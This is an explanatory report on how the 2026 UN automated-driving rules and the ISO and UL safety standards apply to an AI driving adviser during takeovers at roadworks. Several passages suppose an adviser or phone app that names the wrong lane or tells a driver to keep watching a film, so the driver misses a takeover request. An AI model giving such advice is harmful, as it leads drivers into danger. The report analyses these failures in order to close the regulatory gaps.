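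A request ten seconds before the barrier would come about 100 metres too late. The regulation requires the car to issue the request when it detects an unforeseen event, and gives road construction as an example.

An adviser with a live traffic feed might receive data about a closure two kilometres ahead before the lane-keeping system's sensors detect the cones. The regulation doesn't settle whether the closure counts as known to the car when only the adviser has that data. Giving the driving system the same feed directly would be safest, because an early takeover request would then not depend on the adviser's software.

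The car must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement, but these show only that the driver is awake and present. When the takeover request starts, the car must suspend films and similar activities on its own displays, but a film on the driver's phone keeps playing.

### One set of rules under two agreements

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 members adopted rules for a much wider range of automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains that they voted twice because two international agreements apply. The rules exclude assisted driving, so they don't cover an adviser in a Level 2 car.

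| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
| Text adopted | WP.29/2026/137 | WP.29/2026/139 |
| Countries recognise each other's approvals | Yes | No |
| Takes effect | Late January 2027, unless too many parties object | When each country puts it into national law |

The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so it would take 13 objections to stop it. Some reports gave a much earlier date than the notice does. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected entry into force in roughly a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever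 global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated this.

Document 139 has no such date. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists it as the version for the 1998 Agreement. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that under this agreement a vote establishes the regulation, and each country is then expected to start incorporating some or all of it into its own rules or tell WP.29 why it cannot.

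A carmaker can't rely on this version for approval in the meantime. China's representative told the working group that China's national regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and human-machine interfaces.

### What the 2026 rules require of the carmaker

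*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft as relying on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UNECE compares the required level of safety with that of a competent human driver.

The driving system's safety case doesn't automatically include the adviser. But if the car sometimes hands control to a person, the case must cover how people respond. If a carmaker tested takeovers in a quiet cabin and later added a talkative adviser, its tests wouldn't cover takeovers with the adviser present. It should therefore repeat them even if the driving software hasn't changed.

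Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage risk from design to retirement. An auditor can check whether somebody reviews each update to the adviser, but bad advice can still pass a well-run review. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system covering data, testing and changes, so that model updates would not need new approval. This would help a company that updates its language model every month, but the company would decide which updates need new tests with drivers.

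The rules for virtual testing are more directly useful. Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible, and a June 2026 amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also requires them to document each toolchain's scope and limits. For an AI adviser, the simulated driver is usually one of those limits, because checking a simulator against braking tests doesn't show whether real people would follow the advice.

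After launch, manufacturers have to monitor and report on how the driving system performs. Regulators are still discussing which measurements to use. The European Commission presented some to the working group in October, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measurements would help to find dangerous takeovers but wouldn't show whether an adviser had caused them.

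The required data recorder may not capture it either. A proposed amendment to document 139, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, specified that images be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the adviser said "You can keep watching" 20 seconds before a crash, the images would start too late to show how the driver reacted. The developer therefore needs its own log of what the adviser said and when.

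### Users who must take over

The 2026 rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", who must be able to take over, from features that don't. The driver in the roadworks example is a fallback user. Before handing over control, the car has to assess whether the driver is "suitably engaged".

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the October working papers, the adopted criteria include touching the steering wheel and looking towards the area relevant to driving. A driver could do both and still not know which lane is open. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed stricter criteria. The user would have to be physically able to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control, and could look at several relevant areas instead of one. This would be an improvement, especially for a driver checking the mirrors, but the summary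 does not mention testing whether the driver understands the scene.

The same group has proposed other changes that would affect an adviser more directly:

- Telling users to prepare for a takeover would not count as starting the handover. This would let an adviser mention the roadworks two kilometres ahead without using up the time available for the transition.
- The car would suspend films and other activities that it permits only during automated driving. Music and navigation could continue. A conversation with an adviser probably could too, because drivers can also talk to it while driving manually.
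- Warnings would become stronger if the user did not re-engage in time. The car would have to use a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, so speech alone would not be enough.
- If the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would stop the handover and bring itself to a safer state. The adviser could not keep the handover open by continuing to ask questions.

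These are proposals, and the next working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. They already matter because they show where several governments find the adopted text unclear. According to a separate UK paper, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provisions for assessing them. Guidance on interpreting both sets of rules is due for adoption in March 2027, so a developer seeking approval early should agree with the authority on how it will assess the handover.

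### Four standards

Standards are usually voluntary, but engineers use them to support a safety case, and customers often require them. Four are particularly relevant to an adviser.

| Standard | Main question | Example at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if the electronics or software malfunction? | A memory fault changes "right" to "left" |
| ISO 21448 | What happens if the system works as designed but isn't good enough, or people misuse it in foreseeable ways? | The camera misreads dirty cones, or a Level 2 driver starts watching films |
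| ISO/PAS 8800 | What evidence supports the safety of an AI component? | The training data contain few overnight lane closures |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case for an autonomous product cover the hazards it should? | Nobody has considered what happens when the adviser goes silent |

ISO 26262 sets stricter development requirements for more dangerous faults. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. Suppose the fault that sends drivers to the closed lane gets the highest severity rating, 3, and an exposure rating of 3 out of 4. The result then depends on the drivers:

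| Drivers who could avoid the harm | Controllability class | Required integrity level, from A to D |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | C1 | A |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | B |
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | C |

Developers may want to classify the adviser as entertainment, with no special safety requirements, because drivers can ignore it. To justify this, they need evidence that nearly all drivers would recognise a wrong message in time, such as the test with 60 drivers described earlier.

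Many language model errors occur while the software and hardware are working as designed, so they are not faults in this sense. ISO 21448 fits them better. It requires developers to find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from the known ones, and look for others they have missed. It also covers foreseeable misuse, so a developer can't dismiss a driver's overreliance by pointing to a warning in the manual. But developers choose their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them.

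ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It covers requirements, data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. For example, it would help a developer explain why 1,000 recorded lane closures are representative. It is written for AI in production vehicles, so it applies less clearly to an adviser that runs partly on a supplier's servers.

UL 4600 gives the most guidance on organising a safety case. It lists topics the case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. It mainly covers products that operate without human supervision, so a developer can use its hazard lists for a Level 3 adviser but will need other evidence about takeovers. Apart from the controllability classes in ISO 26262, none of the four gives a figure for how many drivers may fail after hearing wrong advice.

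### The roadworks adviser under these rules

A developer who followed the adviser through the approach to the roadworks would get a mixture of tests, arguments and gaps.

| Event | Most relevant rules | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover request sounds | Regulation 157 | Tests of the signal, its timing and the car's response if nobody takes over |
| The driver looks up and touches the wheel | Regulations 157 and 185 | Criteria for being available or engaged, but no test of understanding |
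| The adviser names the wrong lane | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A method for building an argument, with limits the developer has to justify |
| The driver follows the wrong advice | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Ways to assess controllability and misuse, but no standard experiment |
| The driver says "I'm ready" | None specifically | No rule for how much this answer should count |
| A phone app tells the driver to keep watching | None specifically | No approval procedure for the app |

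The last row may show the largest gap. If a carmaker builds the adviser, an approval authority can at least ask how it affects takeovers. If another company supplies it as an app, that company doesn't apply for the car's approval, and the authority may never see the app.

The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency are considering whether a supplier could obtain separate approval for the driving system itself, as suppliers already do for parts such as tyres and lights. Their paper lists three difficulties: dividing the requirements between companies, suppliers withholding information, and unclear legal responsibility. All three would also apply to a conversational adviser, and there is not yet a set of requirements for approving one.

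Suppose the app tells a driver to finish the film, and the driver then misses the takeover request. The carmaker's monitoring might record a failed takeover without showing that the app was running. A carmaker that lets outside advisory apps connect to its cars could require access to their message logs and test takeovers with the apps switched on. It could also mute the apps during a takeover request if they use the car's speakers.
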